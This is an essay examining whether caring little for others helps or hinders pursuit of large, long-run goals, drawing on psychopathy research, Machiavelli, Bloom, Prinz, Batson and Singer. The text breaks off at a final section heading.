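# Does Caring Less About Others Help or Hinder an Agent in Pursuing Large, Long-Run Goals?

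## What the question asks: empathy, moral concern and effectiveness

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether caring little for other people helps or hinders an agent in pursuing large, long-run goals. Some believe that pity and scruples get in the way of such goals. Others believe that an agent without pity and scruples also lacks a lasting purpose, care for its own future and people willing to work with it.

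### Empathy, concern and morality

Much of the disagreement depends on what "caring" means. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read write in *The Nature of Empathy*, "Empathy is many things to many people," and the senses they list range from feeling what another person feels to merely understanding it. Four terms distinguish the main senses. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels, because they feel it. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without sharing it. Empathic concern, which many writers call compassion or sympathy, is a warm wish for a particular other person to fare well. Moral concern is giving weight to others' interests for their own sake, whether or not any feeling accompanies it.

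A surgeon might feel none of her patients' pain, yet read it accurately to work out what is wrong, and stay late to operate because the patient's recovery matters to her. She has cognitive empathy without affective empathy. If she stays out of warmth towards the patient, she also has empathic concern. If she would stay just as late for a patient she dislikes, because she thinks his life counts as much as anyone's, she has moral concern. A con man notices that a widow is lonely, works out what she longs to hear, and uses it to empty her bank account. His cognitive empathy may be better than the surgeon's, but he lacks affective empathy, empathic concern and moral concern.

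The surgeon is a plausible case. Medical researchers often define empathy as a mainly cognitive skill, and *Reliability of Greek version of the Toronto empathy questionnaire in medical students* (2022) cites evidence that deliberate perspective-taking lowers a person's own distress while raising concern for the other. Such distress can make people less likely to help. Spaulding and colleagues describe a study in which adults and schoolchildren watched a video of a woman and her two injured children after a car accident, then had the chance to help them. Sympathy predicted helping among the adults. Schoolchildren whose faces showed personal distress, meaning self-focused upset, helped less.

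The psychologist Daniel Batson ran a series of experiments based on the same distinction. In one, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson raised empathic concern in some of them, either by making the victim seem similar to them or by asking them to imagine how the victim felt. He also gave some participants an easy way to leave, which anyone who helps only to end their own discomfort should take. Participants with high empathic concern tended to help even when they could easily leave. Critics reply that these people may have feared bad memories later, or may have felt partly merged with the victim, so the experiments do not prove that the motive was unselfish. The results are still evidence against the simplest selfish explanation, that people help only to get rid of what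 they feel at that moment.

Empathic concern and moral concern can also conflict. Batson and colleagues found in 1995 that people tended to give a better job, or higher priority for medical treatment, to someone they had come to sympathise with, even though this was unfair. Batson therefore separates altruistic motivation, which aims at a person's welfare, from moral motivation, which follows principles of justice. Nicolai, Hiemisch and Kleemann (2026), in *…And justice for all*, found a similar split among 327 people. Those who reacted more strongly to injustice against others scored higher on environmentally friendly behaviour, but cognitive empathy, affective empathy and compassion had no significant link with it. One correlational study is weak evidence about what motivates people, and sensitivity to injustice is only a rough proxy for moral concern. Still, the result fits the case of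 the surgeon better than the idea that all care for others comes from fellow feeling.

"An agent who cares less" can therefore describe several kinds of agent, including someone who loses affective empathy but keeps moral concern, like the surgeon, and someone who loses both, like the con man. An argument that detachment helps the surgeon doesn't show that losing moral concern helps the con man.

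### Psychopathy and how psychologists measure it

Most of the human evidence on people who care little for others comes from research on psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and, on most definitions, impulsive antisocial conduct. The modern concept owes much to the case descriptions that the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published in 1941. Real psychopaths bear little resemblance to those in film. Wonderly points out in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that they are not especially sadistic, typically score at or above average on intelligence tests, and in many cases manipulate others skillfully.

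The standard instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed while working with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institution's files and scores 20 items, including superficial charm, callousness, impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Each item gets 0, 1 or 2 points, so totals run from 0 to 40, and by convention a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. The average person scores about 4, according to Wonderly. Raters on research projects agree well. In everyday practice, agreement between raters has ranged from .45 (poor) to .92 (excellent), according to *Predicting Institutional Violence* (2025).

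Eighteen of the items fall into two groups, which psychologists call factors. The interpersonal–affective factor has eight items and covers traits such as charm, deceit, callousness and lack of remorse. The lifestyle–antisocial factor has ten and covers impulsivity, irresponsibility and a history of delinquency and crime. The factors correlate at about .5, but Noba's *Psychopathy*, an online textbook chapter, links them to different traits and problems. High interpersonal–affective scores go with narcissism, low empathy and planned aggression. Once researchers control for the overlap between the factors, these scores also go to some extent with assertiveness and low fear. High lifestyle–antisocial scores go with mistrust, hot-tempered aggression and drug problems.

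This structure makes it harder to learn about callousness from people with the diagnosis, because a person with full marks on every other item needs only 6 of the 16 interpersonal–affective points to reach 30. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) reports interpersonal–affective scores as low as 8, fairly close to that minimum, among 178 imprisoned men with totals of 30 or more. The total also includes the item on long-term goals, so if people with high totals turn out to drift from plan to plan, the scoring has partly guaranteed that result, and the result cannot by itself show that callousness causes the drift.

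The evidence is mixed on whether psychopaths in general share the con man's profile of reading people well but being indifferent to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a selective deficit in affective empathy, above all in responses to fearful and sad faces, with perspective-taking intact, but adds that the studies conflict. Radecki and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure empathic concern and perspective-taking in 804 imprisoned men. After the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two scales, men with higher interpersonal–affective scores reported less empathic concern, and men with higher lifestyle–antisocial scores reported less perspective-taking. So the con man resembles people high on the interpersonal–affective factor more than he resembles everyone with a high total psychopathy score. However, the perspective-taking scale relies on the men's own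 reports of their "tendency to spontaneously adopt" other people's point of view, so a man who can read people well but seldom bothers to would get a low score.

Radecki and colleagues also object that earlier researchers often used the same empathic concern scale but said it measured "affective empathy". A published claim that psychopaths lack affective empathy may therefore rest on how they answered questions about sympathy.

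In 2009 Christopher Patrick and colleagues proposed the triarchic model, which splits psychopathy into three components to reconcile rival definitions. Boldness is fearless dominance, which includes social confidence, calm under stress and a taste for adventure. Meanness is callous exploitation, with contempt for others and little capacity for attachment. Disinhibition is poor impulse control, together with hostility and trouble managing emotion. Some researchers dispute the structure of the model's questionnaire. In one sample of about a hundred people, which *As Far as the Eye Can See* (2017) covers, meanness correlated with boldness at .43 and with disinhibition at .53, while boldness and disinhibition were not significantly correlated. With correlations of that size, many people could be both callous and self-controlled.

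Anyone who thinks callousness is useful presumably has in mind people who are bold and mean but control their impulses. It is unclear whether such people count as psychopaths. Under the triarchic model, a diagnosis requires disinhibition together with boldness or meanness, and Noba leaves open whether a ruthless corporate executive with these traits would qualify.

Definitions also differ over crime and healthy traits. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) compares Hare's model, which gives weight to crime and a deviant way of life, with Patrick's triarchic model and the model of Scott Lilienfeld, who co-designed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Patrick and Lilienfeld both treat crime as a possible result of psychopathy, not part of its definition. Both also include traits that most people would be glad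 to have, such as resistance to stress, which Lilienfeld's questionnaire groups with social influence and fearlessness as "fearless dominance". The choice of definition can therefore affect whether psychopathy appears to make people more effective. If a psychopathy score includes confidence, a link between high scores and success may come from the confidence alone, while callousness has no effect or even makes success less likely.

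Psychologists often study psychopathy alongside narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (a cynical and calculating readiness to manipulate). They call the three the "dark triad", and many now add sadism, the enjoyment of others' suffering. These traits tend to occur together, but they differ in planning, which matters for long-run goals. Machiavellians plan, at least by definition, whereas impulsivity counts towards a diagnosis of psychopathy on the PCL-R.

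The choice of people to study matters as much as the choice of instrument. Researchers have studied psychopathy mainly in prisons, and according to *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* (2021), this has put the emphasis on crime at the expense of personality. Prisons also hold people whose plans went wrong, so these samples miss callous people who never get caught. Such people would also score nothing on the PCL-R's items for juvenile delinquency or revoked parole. Most research on the general public relies on self-report questionnaires, and many of the participants are university students, so a "high" score may mean only that someone is somewhat more callous than other students.

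Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on these choices. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies of 11,497 people outside prisons and clinics. Studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter version gave a combined rate of 1.2 per cent, and studies that used other instruments gave 5.4 per cent. In the North American reference samples, 15.7 per cent of male and 10.3 per cent of female prisoners reach the PCL-R threshold. The review also reports a rate of 12.9 per cent for people in business and professional organisations, but this comes from three studies that used different instruments and had 668 participants in total. Most of the evidence favours treating psychopathy as a matter of degree, so all these percentages depend on where researchers set the cutoff.

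Prison studies therefore mostly cover people who are strongly callous and have poor self-control, while questionnaire studies mostly cover mildly callous people who manage their lives reasonably well. Few people in either group have pursued a large goal for decades.

### Four stages of effectiveness

Instrumental effectiveness is how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever their moral worth. By this standard, a tyrant who sets out to subdue his neighbours and succeeds is more effective than a kind reformer whose movement collapses. But if the tyrant wanted a dynasty that would outlast him and lost the throne in three years, he failed, even if many people feared him while he ruled.

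A large goal, such as ridding a continent of a disease, takes years and changes the lives of many people. To achieve it, an agent has to adopt the goal, stick to it, gain the means (allies, money, power) and use them well. Low empathy could help at one of these four stages and hinder at another.

In the campaign against the disease, someone unmoved by the illness of strangers may never adopt the goal, though a desire for fame might motivate them instead. Over the following years, a campaigner who suffers with every patient may burn out or abandon the plan to help the patient in front of her, while one who feels nothing may lose interest. To gain the means to carry out the plan, a campaigner can use charm and ruthlessness to win an appointment, but may be denied the next one after breaking too many promises. The money then has to go where it saves the most lives, which may require refusing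 a dying child whose treatment would cost as much as a thousand vaccinations. A leader who finds that refusal easy has an advantage, unless his coldness has also led staff to hide bad news from him.

Evidence about one stage doesn't settle questions about the others. A finding that callous people win more promotions would be evidence about gaining the means to pursue a goal, but it wouldn't show whether they use their positions well or ever had a goal larger than the promotion. A prisoner who cannot keep to a plan for a week fails at holding to a goal, but philosophers dispute whether such failures come from a lack of feeling for others or from something else that happens to accompany it.

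The three main positions emphasize different stages of pursuing a goal. Those who see empathy as a hindrance argue that feeling for particular people pulls an agent away from the choices a large goal requires, especially choices about using power and money well. Their opponents argue that an agent without concern for others has little reason to adopt a goal beyond itself, sticks poorly to its plans and drives away the allies it needs. A third group argues that the answer depends on how the agent is built. They think an agent could have intelligence, patience and purpose without any feeling for others, and that the troubles of human psychopaths reveal little about agents in general.

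## The case that empathy gets in the way of large goals

People who regard empathy as a handicap disagree about why. Machiavelli thought scruples keep a ruler from using means that work. Some psychologists worry more that sharing others' distress wears out the people who try to help. Others, chiefly the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, object that people feel empathy for whoever is close and visible, while most of the people a large goal affects are neither.

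### Scruple and the ruler's means

In *The Prince*, a handbook for rulers from about 1513, Machiavelli thinks most people are ungrateful and false, and will desert a ruler as soon as he needs them. He concludes that a ruler who always behaves well among such people will lose his state to someone who doesn't. To keep it, he must "know how to do wrong", and do it or refrain as circumstances require.

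Several of Machiavelli's examples contrast what looks kind now with what does good later. A ruler who wants to seem generous spends his fortune, then has to raise taxes, and ends up both poor and hated. One who accepts a reputation for meanness can pay for his wars out of savings and leave most people's money alone. Machiavelli makes a similar argument about mercy, on the grounds that a few executions hurt only the people who die, while disorder hurts everyone. Cesare Borgia was known for cruelty, yet he united the Romagna and brought it peace, while the Florentines, anxious to avoid a reputation for cruelty, allowed Pistoia to be ruined. Machiavelli also thinks that cruelty held Hannibal's mixed army together far from home, whereas Scipio's soldiers mutinied in Spain because he was too lenient. He advises a ruler to break promises when keeping them would harm him and the reasons for making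 them have gone, while still appearing faithful.

This is a strong argument against a ruler who can never bring himself to do harm, but much weaker support for one who cares about no one. Machiavelli prefers Borgia to the Florentines because, on his account, fewer people suffered under Borgia, and a person with a great deal of moral concern would also give that reason weight. A health minister who seals off a town to stop an epidemic might reason the same way and still be troubled by the decision. Machiavelli also says the prince should keep to the good where he can. The prince needs to be able to overrule his pity, but he can still feel it.

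Machiavelli also sets a limit that a callous ruler could easily overstep. Fear keeps a prince safe only if his subjects don't also hate him, so he must leave their property and women alone and kill only for a clear cause. Machiavelli's own cases don't show that cruelty works. In chapter 19 he reviews the Roman emperors from Marcus Aurelius to Maximinus. Only Marcus died honoured among the three he calls humane, and only Severus ended well among the four he calls cruel. He attributes Marcus's success to an inherited title and Severus's to courage and cunning. Caracalla, one of the cruel emperors who failed, had killed a centurion's brother and threatened the centurion daily, yet kept him in his bodyguard, and the centurion murdered him. A ruler who understood how people feel about a brother's death would have moved the centurion to another post.

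### Nerve or coldness?

Dutton (2012), in *What Psychopaths Teach Us about How to Succeed*, makes a modern version of the argument, about personality rather than statecraft. He compares psychopathic traits to the dials on a studio mixing desk. Turning every dial to maximum is no use to anyone, but a person with fearlessness, focus, mental toughness and lack of empathy turned up higher than the rest might make an outstanding surgeon. A British neurosurgeon, whom he calls Dr Geraghty, told him, "I have no compassion for those whom I operate on." Jon Moulton, a London venture capitalist, counts insensitivity among his most valuable traits because it lets him sleep when others can't.

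Lack of empathy is only one of these dials, and in most of the examples another dial explains the success at least as well. Moulton's sound sleep could come from low anxiety. Dutton suggests that an arsonist might, in a parallel life, have been the hero who drags a family out of a burning house, but that takes fearlessness and, if anything, some concern for the family. Geraghty needs steady hands and full attention, and a calm surgeon who cared about his patients would have both. He says he becomes cold when he enters the operating theatre, and that he stamped out emotion over many years. His detachment sounds like a professional skill, which other surgeons could learn without being callous at home.

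One example does seem to depend on callousness. A chief executive told Dutton that the road to the top is easier "if you lever yourself up on others". But the remark is about getting promoted, and one executive's opinion is poor evidence even about promotion.

Dutton also asked 30 students, half with high and half with low scores on a psychopathy questionnaire, to watch five people cross a stage and pick out the one hiding a handkerchief. The carrier had £100 at stake, to give them a reason to be nervous. More than 70 per cent of the high scorers chose correctly, against 30 per cent of the low scorers, a gap of about six people with 15 in each group. Spotting a nervous person depends on reading others well, so even if the result holds up in larger samples, it would be evidence of an advantage in cognitive empathy and little evidence that caring less helps.

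Boldness and meanness tend to go together, so to show that callousness helps, researchers would need to compare people who are equally bold but differ in callousness. None of Dutton's examples does this. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The donors scored higher than ordinary people on empathic concern and lower on psychopathy, yet they had volunteered for surgery they did not need, which suggests that people can be bold without being callous.

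### Distress that wears people out

Cold people might persist longer than campaigners who suffer with every patient. Bloom makes this point when he says that the best doctors, therapists and philanthropists "don't feel the suffering of others", a remark that Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes in its review of *Against Empathy*.

In their 2014 review *Empathy and compassion*, the neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki distinguish empathic distress, which makes an observer want to get away, from compassion (or empathic concern), which makes the observer want to help.

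Klimecki, Singer and colleagues tested whether training could move people from one reaction to the other. Participants watched short films of people suffering, then practised sharing others' feelings. After this empathy training they reported more unpleasant emotion, and brain scans showed more activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, regions that also respond to a person's own pain. The same participants then trained in compassion, with exercises that extend goodwill from loved ones to strangers. Their unpleasant feelings decreased, their pleasant feelings increased, and activity rose in other regions, including parts of the brain's reward system. A comparison group that practised memory techniques did not show these changes.

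Even a simple instruction can change how much empathy and personal distress people feel. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* describes an experiment in which Batson and colleagues played participants a radio interview with a person in serious need. They told some participants to imagine how that person felt, some to imagine how they themselves would feel in that situation, and some to stay detached. Both kinds of imagining produced more empathy and more altruistic motivation than detachment, but imagining oneself in the situation also produced more personal distress.

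These experiments cover only minutes or days, so the nearest evidence about working life comes from surveys. Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety (2013) surveyed more than 7,000 physicians. Those who reported more personal distress also reported more compassion fatigue, while those with more empathic concern reported more satisfaction from caring for patients. The survey can't establish which came first, since exhausted doctors may become easier to upset. Still, it fits the training studies, and together they suggest that people who plan to work on suffering for decades should try to lose the distress without losing the concern. *Against Empathy*, a physician's review of Bloom's book (Coulehan 2017), credits cognitive empathy with building trust and making diagnosis more accurate, so doctors have reason to keep that too.

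Compassion, like empathy, may wear people down. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, agree that doctors who dwell on their patients' pain may become too overwhelmed to treat them. But they add that anyone greatly concerned about suffering will notice how much of it there is and how little one person can relieve, and that this thought could be crushing even for someone who doesn't share patients' pain. An agent with no concern at all would escape that burden but would also lose one of the main reasons for doing the work.

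### The near, the few and the vivid

The objection most relevant to large goals is that empathy is selective. Bloom (2016), in *Against Empathy*, compares affective empathy to a spotlight that picks out certain people in the present and leaves everyone else in the dark, including people who will live later and people who look or sound different. He also calls it "innumerate", because nobody can feel the separate pains of a million malaria patients. Many worthwhile policies burden people we can see today for the sake of benefits that are still abstract. According to *The Dangers of Empathy* (2015), a summary of his earlier essay, Bloom thinks such policies may require us to override empathy. He would treat empathy like anger, as useful in its place but subject to reason.

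Prinz (2011), in a paper also called *Against Empathy*, goes further and hopes for empathy's "extirpation". He cites brain-imaging research in which white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to the pain of their own group, and studies of mock juries whose sentences depended on how much emotion the victim showed. His main worry is that helping a few individuals affected by an epidemic or the destruction of an environment will not stop it, and attention to them can distract people from measures that would. With empathy, he writes, "we ignore the forest fire, while watering a smoldering tree." He would rather decide where aid goes by comparing needs, costs and long-term results, and rely on outrage at injustice and pleasure in helping to motivate people.

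Both men draw on the experiment about medical priority mentioned earlier, from Batson's *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995). Batson and colleagues played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old on the waiting list of a charity for children with fatal illnesses. They told half the participants to stay objective and half to imagine how Sheri felt. Participants could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Of those told to imagine her feelings, 73 per cent moved her, compared with 33 per cent of those told to stay objective. Participants who favoured the person they felt for tended to agree that doing so was less fair and less moral, so they hadn't simply forgotten what fairness required.

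The experiment is good evidence that feeling for one person can override a fair rule. It supports Bloom and Prinz less clearly, because the feeling Batson studies, as he explains in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), is empathic concern, which is close to what they recommend in place of empathy. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, a small experiment with 27 people, found a similar pattern. Participants who felt concern for the person responsible for a 90–10 split of money rated the split as fairer (2.16 on average, against 1.15) and felt less outrage about it. Persson and Savulescu object that people also feel more compassion for friends than for strangers, and more for one child than for a crowd, so replacing empathy with compassion leaves much of the bias in place.

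Prinz also argues that empathy is a weak motive. He relies on *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, in which Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997) argue that empathy by itself leads at best to superficial help, and that a sense of overlap between self and other explains help that requires more sacrifice. Persson and Savulescu object that if empathy is too weak to move people, it can't also lead them badly astray. But Prinz can reply that a weak motive can still sway a decision that requires no sacrifice. The participants gave up nothing by moving Sheri up the list, and officials who allocate other people's money make similar decisions every day.

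### How well the experiments have held up

The best-known evidence on how people respond to vivid individuals is a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, who gave participants five dollars and a chance to donate to Save the Children. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans and $1.43 for those who read both. Psychologists call the greater generosity towards a particular person the identifiable victim effect.

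Later research has found much less support for the identifiable victim effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the available studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of about .05, so identifying the victim accounted for roughly a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how people responded. The effect was clearer when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for the situation. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated parts of the Rokia study with 1,004 participants and found no effect.

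Vivid cases do sometimes matter. In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Europe. Slovic and colleagues found that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose more than fiftyfold, then fell back within weeks. A famous photograph is an extreme case, and publicity and social pressure must have played some part. But the pattern would worry someone with a long-run goal, because the refugees still needed help after donations fell.

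A related finding, compassion fade, is that people feel and give less as the number of victims grows. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that a single identified child attracted more money for medical treatment than a group of eight children who needed the same total sum. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues later found that both feeling and giving dropped between one child and two. Marcus Butts and colleagues combined the research in 2019 and found that larger groups of victims reduced people's willingness to help on average, partly because people expected less satisfaction from helping and thought their help would make less difference. This finding has held up better than the identifiable victim effect, although lack of feeling is only part of the explanation.

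Whether people give less for eight children than for one hardly matters for large goals, because giving the same amount for a million children as for one already leaves the million with too little. Psychologists call this failure scope insensitivity. In a well-known survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

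But removing empathy probably wouldn't fix this. Someone who felt nothing for birds could be just as bad at imagining 200,000 of them, and would probably offer nothing. Similarly, when Small and colleagues encouraged donors to think analytically, gifts to Rokia fell, but gifts to the anonymous millions did not rise. The failed replication is a reason to be cautious about that result. If it is right, though, taking away the feeling made donors more consistent only by making them less generous.

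### Whether people can point empathy elsewhere

Defenders of empathy accept most of these biases but deny that they are fixed. Persson and Savulescu argue that empathizing means imagining what another person feels, which people can do on purpose. Someone who feels nothing for the victims of a distant flood can notice that distance makes their suffering no less bad, picture one of them in detail, and remind herself that the others are just as real. Her concern will grow, though probably not in proportion to the numbers. Persson and Savulescu think Bloom may be right about how to design a policy but wrong about how to get people to carry it out, since a fair plan is useless if nobody is motivated to act on it. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, likewise defends empathy that people regulate. *How the case against empathy overreaches* (2023) objects that critics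 infer too much from how empathy usually works.

Some experiments support them. In a 2011 study, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed people either one child or eight children from Darfur. Participants felt less compassion for the eight, but only when they expected to be asked for money. They seemed to be suppressing their feelings to avoid an expensive commitment, which suggests they could have felt more. Karina Schumann, Jamil Zaki and Carol Dweck found in 2014 that people who believed empathy can grow tried harder to empathize when it was difficult, for example by listening longer to someone of another race. Concern for one person can also spread to a group. In *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues found that participants who came to feel for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man also became more favourable to people with AIDS or homeless people in general.

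None of this guarantees better choices about scale. A more favourable attitude to homeless people does not by itself produce a sound housing policy. Law and colleagues even found that, among ordinary people, those who thought empathy more malleable cared less about whether their giving was effective. Redirecting empathy also takes repeated effort, whereas a donor who sets up a monthly payment to whichever charity saves the most lives for the money has to overcome the bias only once.

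Law and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether empathy interferes with large-scale giving. Besides the organ donors, they recruited 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to find where donations do the most good, and 176 ordinary people. The effective altruists gave away 15.5 per cent of their income on average and the organ donors 10.5 per cent. The effective altruists did better than ordinary people on most of the reasoning tests, but were no higher in empathy and were worse at recognising emotions in written statements. The organ donors had unusually high empathy. Both groups were more willing than ordinary people to favour distant strangers, and both more often chose the effective charity when dividing money between an effective and an ineffective one.

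The researchers then combined several measures into one score for empathy and others into one for reasoning. In both altruistic groups, people with higher empathy scores gave more to the effective charities, even after controlling for reasoning. The empathy score had no significant negative link with any measure of altruism in any group, but the reasoning score had some. Effective altruists and ordinary people with higher reasoning scores gave a smaller share of their income to charity, perhaps because they thought harder about what else the money could buy.

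This is strong evidence against the idea that warm people are bound to be parochial, but it tests Bloom's claim only indirectly. The empathy score combined empathic concern, low psychopathy and the ability to identify one's own emotions, none of which measures whether somebody feels a stranger's pain. Bloom could accept every result and say that the donors were compassionate, as he recommends. The effective altruists also support his case, since they gave the most but had only ordinary levels of empathy.

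### How much caring the argument would remove

Bloom has never recommended indifference. In the Guernica interview *The Trouble with Empathy*, he notes that some people use "empathy" to mean kindness, love and everything else that is good, and says he is in favour of all those things. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Quoted*, he traces goodness to "distanced feelings of compassion and kindness", together with intelligence, self-control and a sense of justice. In *Empathy and Its Discontents* (2017), he calls compassion "a better prod to moral action". Persson and Savulescu point out that when Bloom imagines designing a child, he says he would keep empathy but make sure that reason could override it.

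Bloom's argument therefore favours someone like the surgeon who works late for a patient she dislikes, not the con man. He objects to the spotlight because it leaves out people whose suffering matters just as much, which makes no sense to someone who thinks that nobody's suffering matters. An agent without affective empathy or moral concern would be free of the spotlight's bias, but would also have no reason to care about the people it leaves out.

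A more radical proposal is to use feeling to choose a goal and then set the feeling aside. In *Discarding empathy to save the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Falkovich (2016) argues that once you have decided to improve the world, emotional empathy is a bias to discard when you choose how. One commenter objected that this means turning yourself into a sociopath. Another thought it might not be so bad to choose what to do as a decent person would and then carry it out as a sociopath would. But in large projects, choosing what to do is rarely separate from carrying it out. A government that decides to build a dam must keep deciding for years what to do about the villages in the valley. A planner who has stopped feeling anything for the villagers will need another way to notice when the harm has grown too great. Careful measurement might work, provided that someone keeps measuring and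 still thinks the villagers matter.

### "Suicidal empathy"

A cruder version of the argument reached a mass audience in February 2025, when Elon Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". He was drawing on Gad Saad, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, who uses the phrase "suicidal empathy" for compassion that societies extend to the wrong people at their own expense. Saad's examples include putting illegal immigrants before citizens and criminals before their victims. Musk added that he believes in empathy and in caring about others, but that people should also have empathy for civilisation as a whole.

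Saad and Musk share Bloom's point that sympathy for a visible person can hide costs to people out of view. Alan Kurdi's photograph shows how strongly one image can move the public. But much of the psychological evidence points against Saad's diagnosis. If people feel most for those who resemble them, as Prinz argues, they will usually care too little about foreigners. Critics also reply that calling empathy a weakness makes it easier to excuse cruelty, and that the real disagreement is over facts. Whether a given level of immigration damages a country depends on its effects on wages, crime, public services and much else. Someone with little empathy might support it for economic growth, while someone with a great deal might oppose it out of sympathy for low-paid workers. Musk's appeal to civilisation as a whole also relies on concern for others, since he is asking people to care about millions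 of strangers, many of them not yet born.

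## The case that an agent who cares for no one has no large purpose

Machiavelli, Bloom and Prinz all start from someone who already has a large goal, and ask what gets in the way. But the philosopher Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics* (1993), doubts that a person with neither empathic concern nor moral concern would find a lasting purpose in the first place. His argument comes in the last chapter, where he asks why anyone should act morally, and his main example is the psychopath as Hervey Cleckley described him.

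### Cleckley's patients

While working at a state hospital in Georgia, Cleckley noticed that about an eighth of his patients fitted no existing diagnosis. According to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*, they passed mental examinations, talked pleasantly and saw nothing wrong with themselves, but their records showed they couldn't manage an ordinary life. One of them, a veteran and boxer called Max, sculpted religious figures from chewed bread and presented them to the staff. He said he was a gifted artist and asked for leave to buy paints, then a private room to use as a studio, then parole. The hospital granted each request. Once released, he got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

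Max could plan. He used each gift to set up his next request, and he read the staff well enough to know what would impress them. But he seems to have had no use for his freedom once he had it. Another patient's mother thought her daughter meant to stop doing terrible things, but said "she doesn't mean it enough to matter".

The last of Cleckley's 16 criteria for psychopathy, as listed by Psychology Wiki, is "Failure to follow any life plan". *Psychopathic Personality*, an encyclopaedia article that draws on his work, adds that the psychopath's failures deprive him of the things he says he most wants. This is a serious criticism of his instrumental effectiveness because it concerns his failure to achieve his own goals.

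As evidence about callous people in general, though, the cases have the same weaknesses as the prison studies. Hostos Community College notes that Cleckley concentrated on patients committed to hospital and drew his criteria from their histories. He was therefore unlikely to meet callous people who were doing well, and anyone with a life plan fitted the criteria less closely. *Cleckley's psychopaths*, a later study that rated the book's detailed histories, counted only 15. *The Great American Disorder* (2026), a Norwegian journal's retrospective on the book, finds that Cleckley struggled to keep a sober clinical tone in them, which is a reason to read them as one psychiatrist's impressions.

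Cleckley's criteria also cover much more than indifference to other people. They include a "general poverty in major affective reactions", and he wrote that for the psychopath beauty, goodness, love, horror and humour "have no actual meaning". A man who gets nothing from music, beauty or jokes has little to build a life around, whatever he feels about people. So the patients may have drifted because they didn't care about anything, and their indifference to people may have been only part of that.

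### From King Lear to the point of view of the universe

Singer begins by noting that psychopaths seem to enjoy themselves, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that virtue makes people happy. Cleckley received countless letters from psychopaths' desperate parents and spouses, but almost none from psychopaths themselves. One psychopath called himself a clown at heart, "but a happy one". Singer considers the replies that psychopaths are practised liars and that people who have never felt deep attachment can't know what they are missing. But a psychopath could say the same of people who have never known the excitement of complete irresponsibility. Singer thinks the dispute is hard to resolve, and turns from happiness to meaning.

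Here he relies on Cleckley, who tried to explain a pattern in the lives of his own patients. They would do well in a job for a while and then, at the height of their success, commit some petty crime that was easy to detect. Cleckley compared them to children who have to sit through *King Lear*, and who fidget and misbehave because they can't enjoy the play as adults do. Cleckley thought psychopaths can't take an interest in love, family or professional success, so they cause trouble to relieve their boredom. He admitted that this might be impossible to establish scientifically.

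Singer then asks why enjoyment couldn't be enough to give the psychopath's life a meaning. His answer relies on the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people often miss happiness when they aim directly at it but find it while pursuing something else. He suggests that happiness evolved as an internal reward for progress towards a goal, because humans survive by acting for purposes. A person whose only goal is the reward has nothing to make progress towards. Singer concludes that the psychopath's life is meaningless because it "looks inward to the pleasures of the present moment", whereas more normal lives serve some larger purpose.

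Singer calls a selfish person who plans ahead a prudent egoist. Singer thinks such a person can find meaning for a time, but will reach his target and discover that he needs another. People who work hard to build up a small business, telling themselves they will stop when they can live comfortably, carry on long after they have passed that point. When Dennis Levine, a Wall Street banker, earned $20,000 a year, he thought he could make $100,000, and when he earned $1 million, he thought he could make $3 million, because somebody else was always earning more. He made another $11 million by trading on confidential information about takeovers, and went to prison. Some insider traders are presumably never caught, but Singer doubts that even they find fulfilment in having more money.

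He suggests that a purpose people don't outgrow would have to be broader than their own interests. The obvious candidate is the ethical point of view, from which everyone's interests count equally. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick called it "the point of view of the universe".

The Levine example is the weakest part of the argument if the question is effectiveness. A man who raises his target whenever he reaches it may never be satisfied, but he won't run out of things to do. Someone who kept doubling the size of his company for forty years would be pursuing a large, long-run goal, even if it gave him little joy. Singer also treats endlessness as a fault in money-making but a merit in ethics, which nobody can outgrow until every ethical task is complete. To justify that difference, he would have to show that ethical work satisfies people as they go along, and Levine's story is not evidence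 of that.

### How much Singer claims

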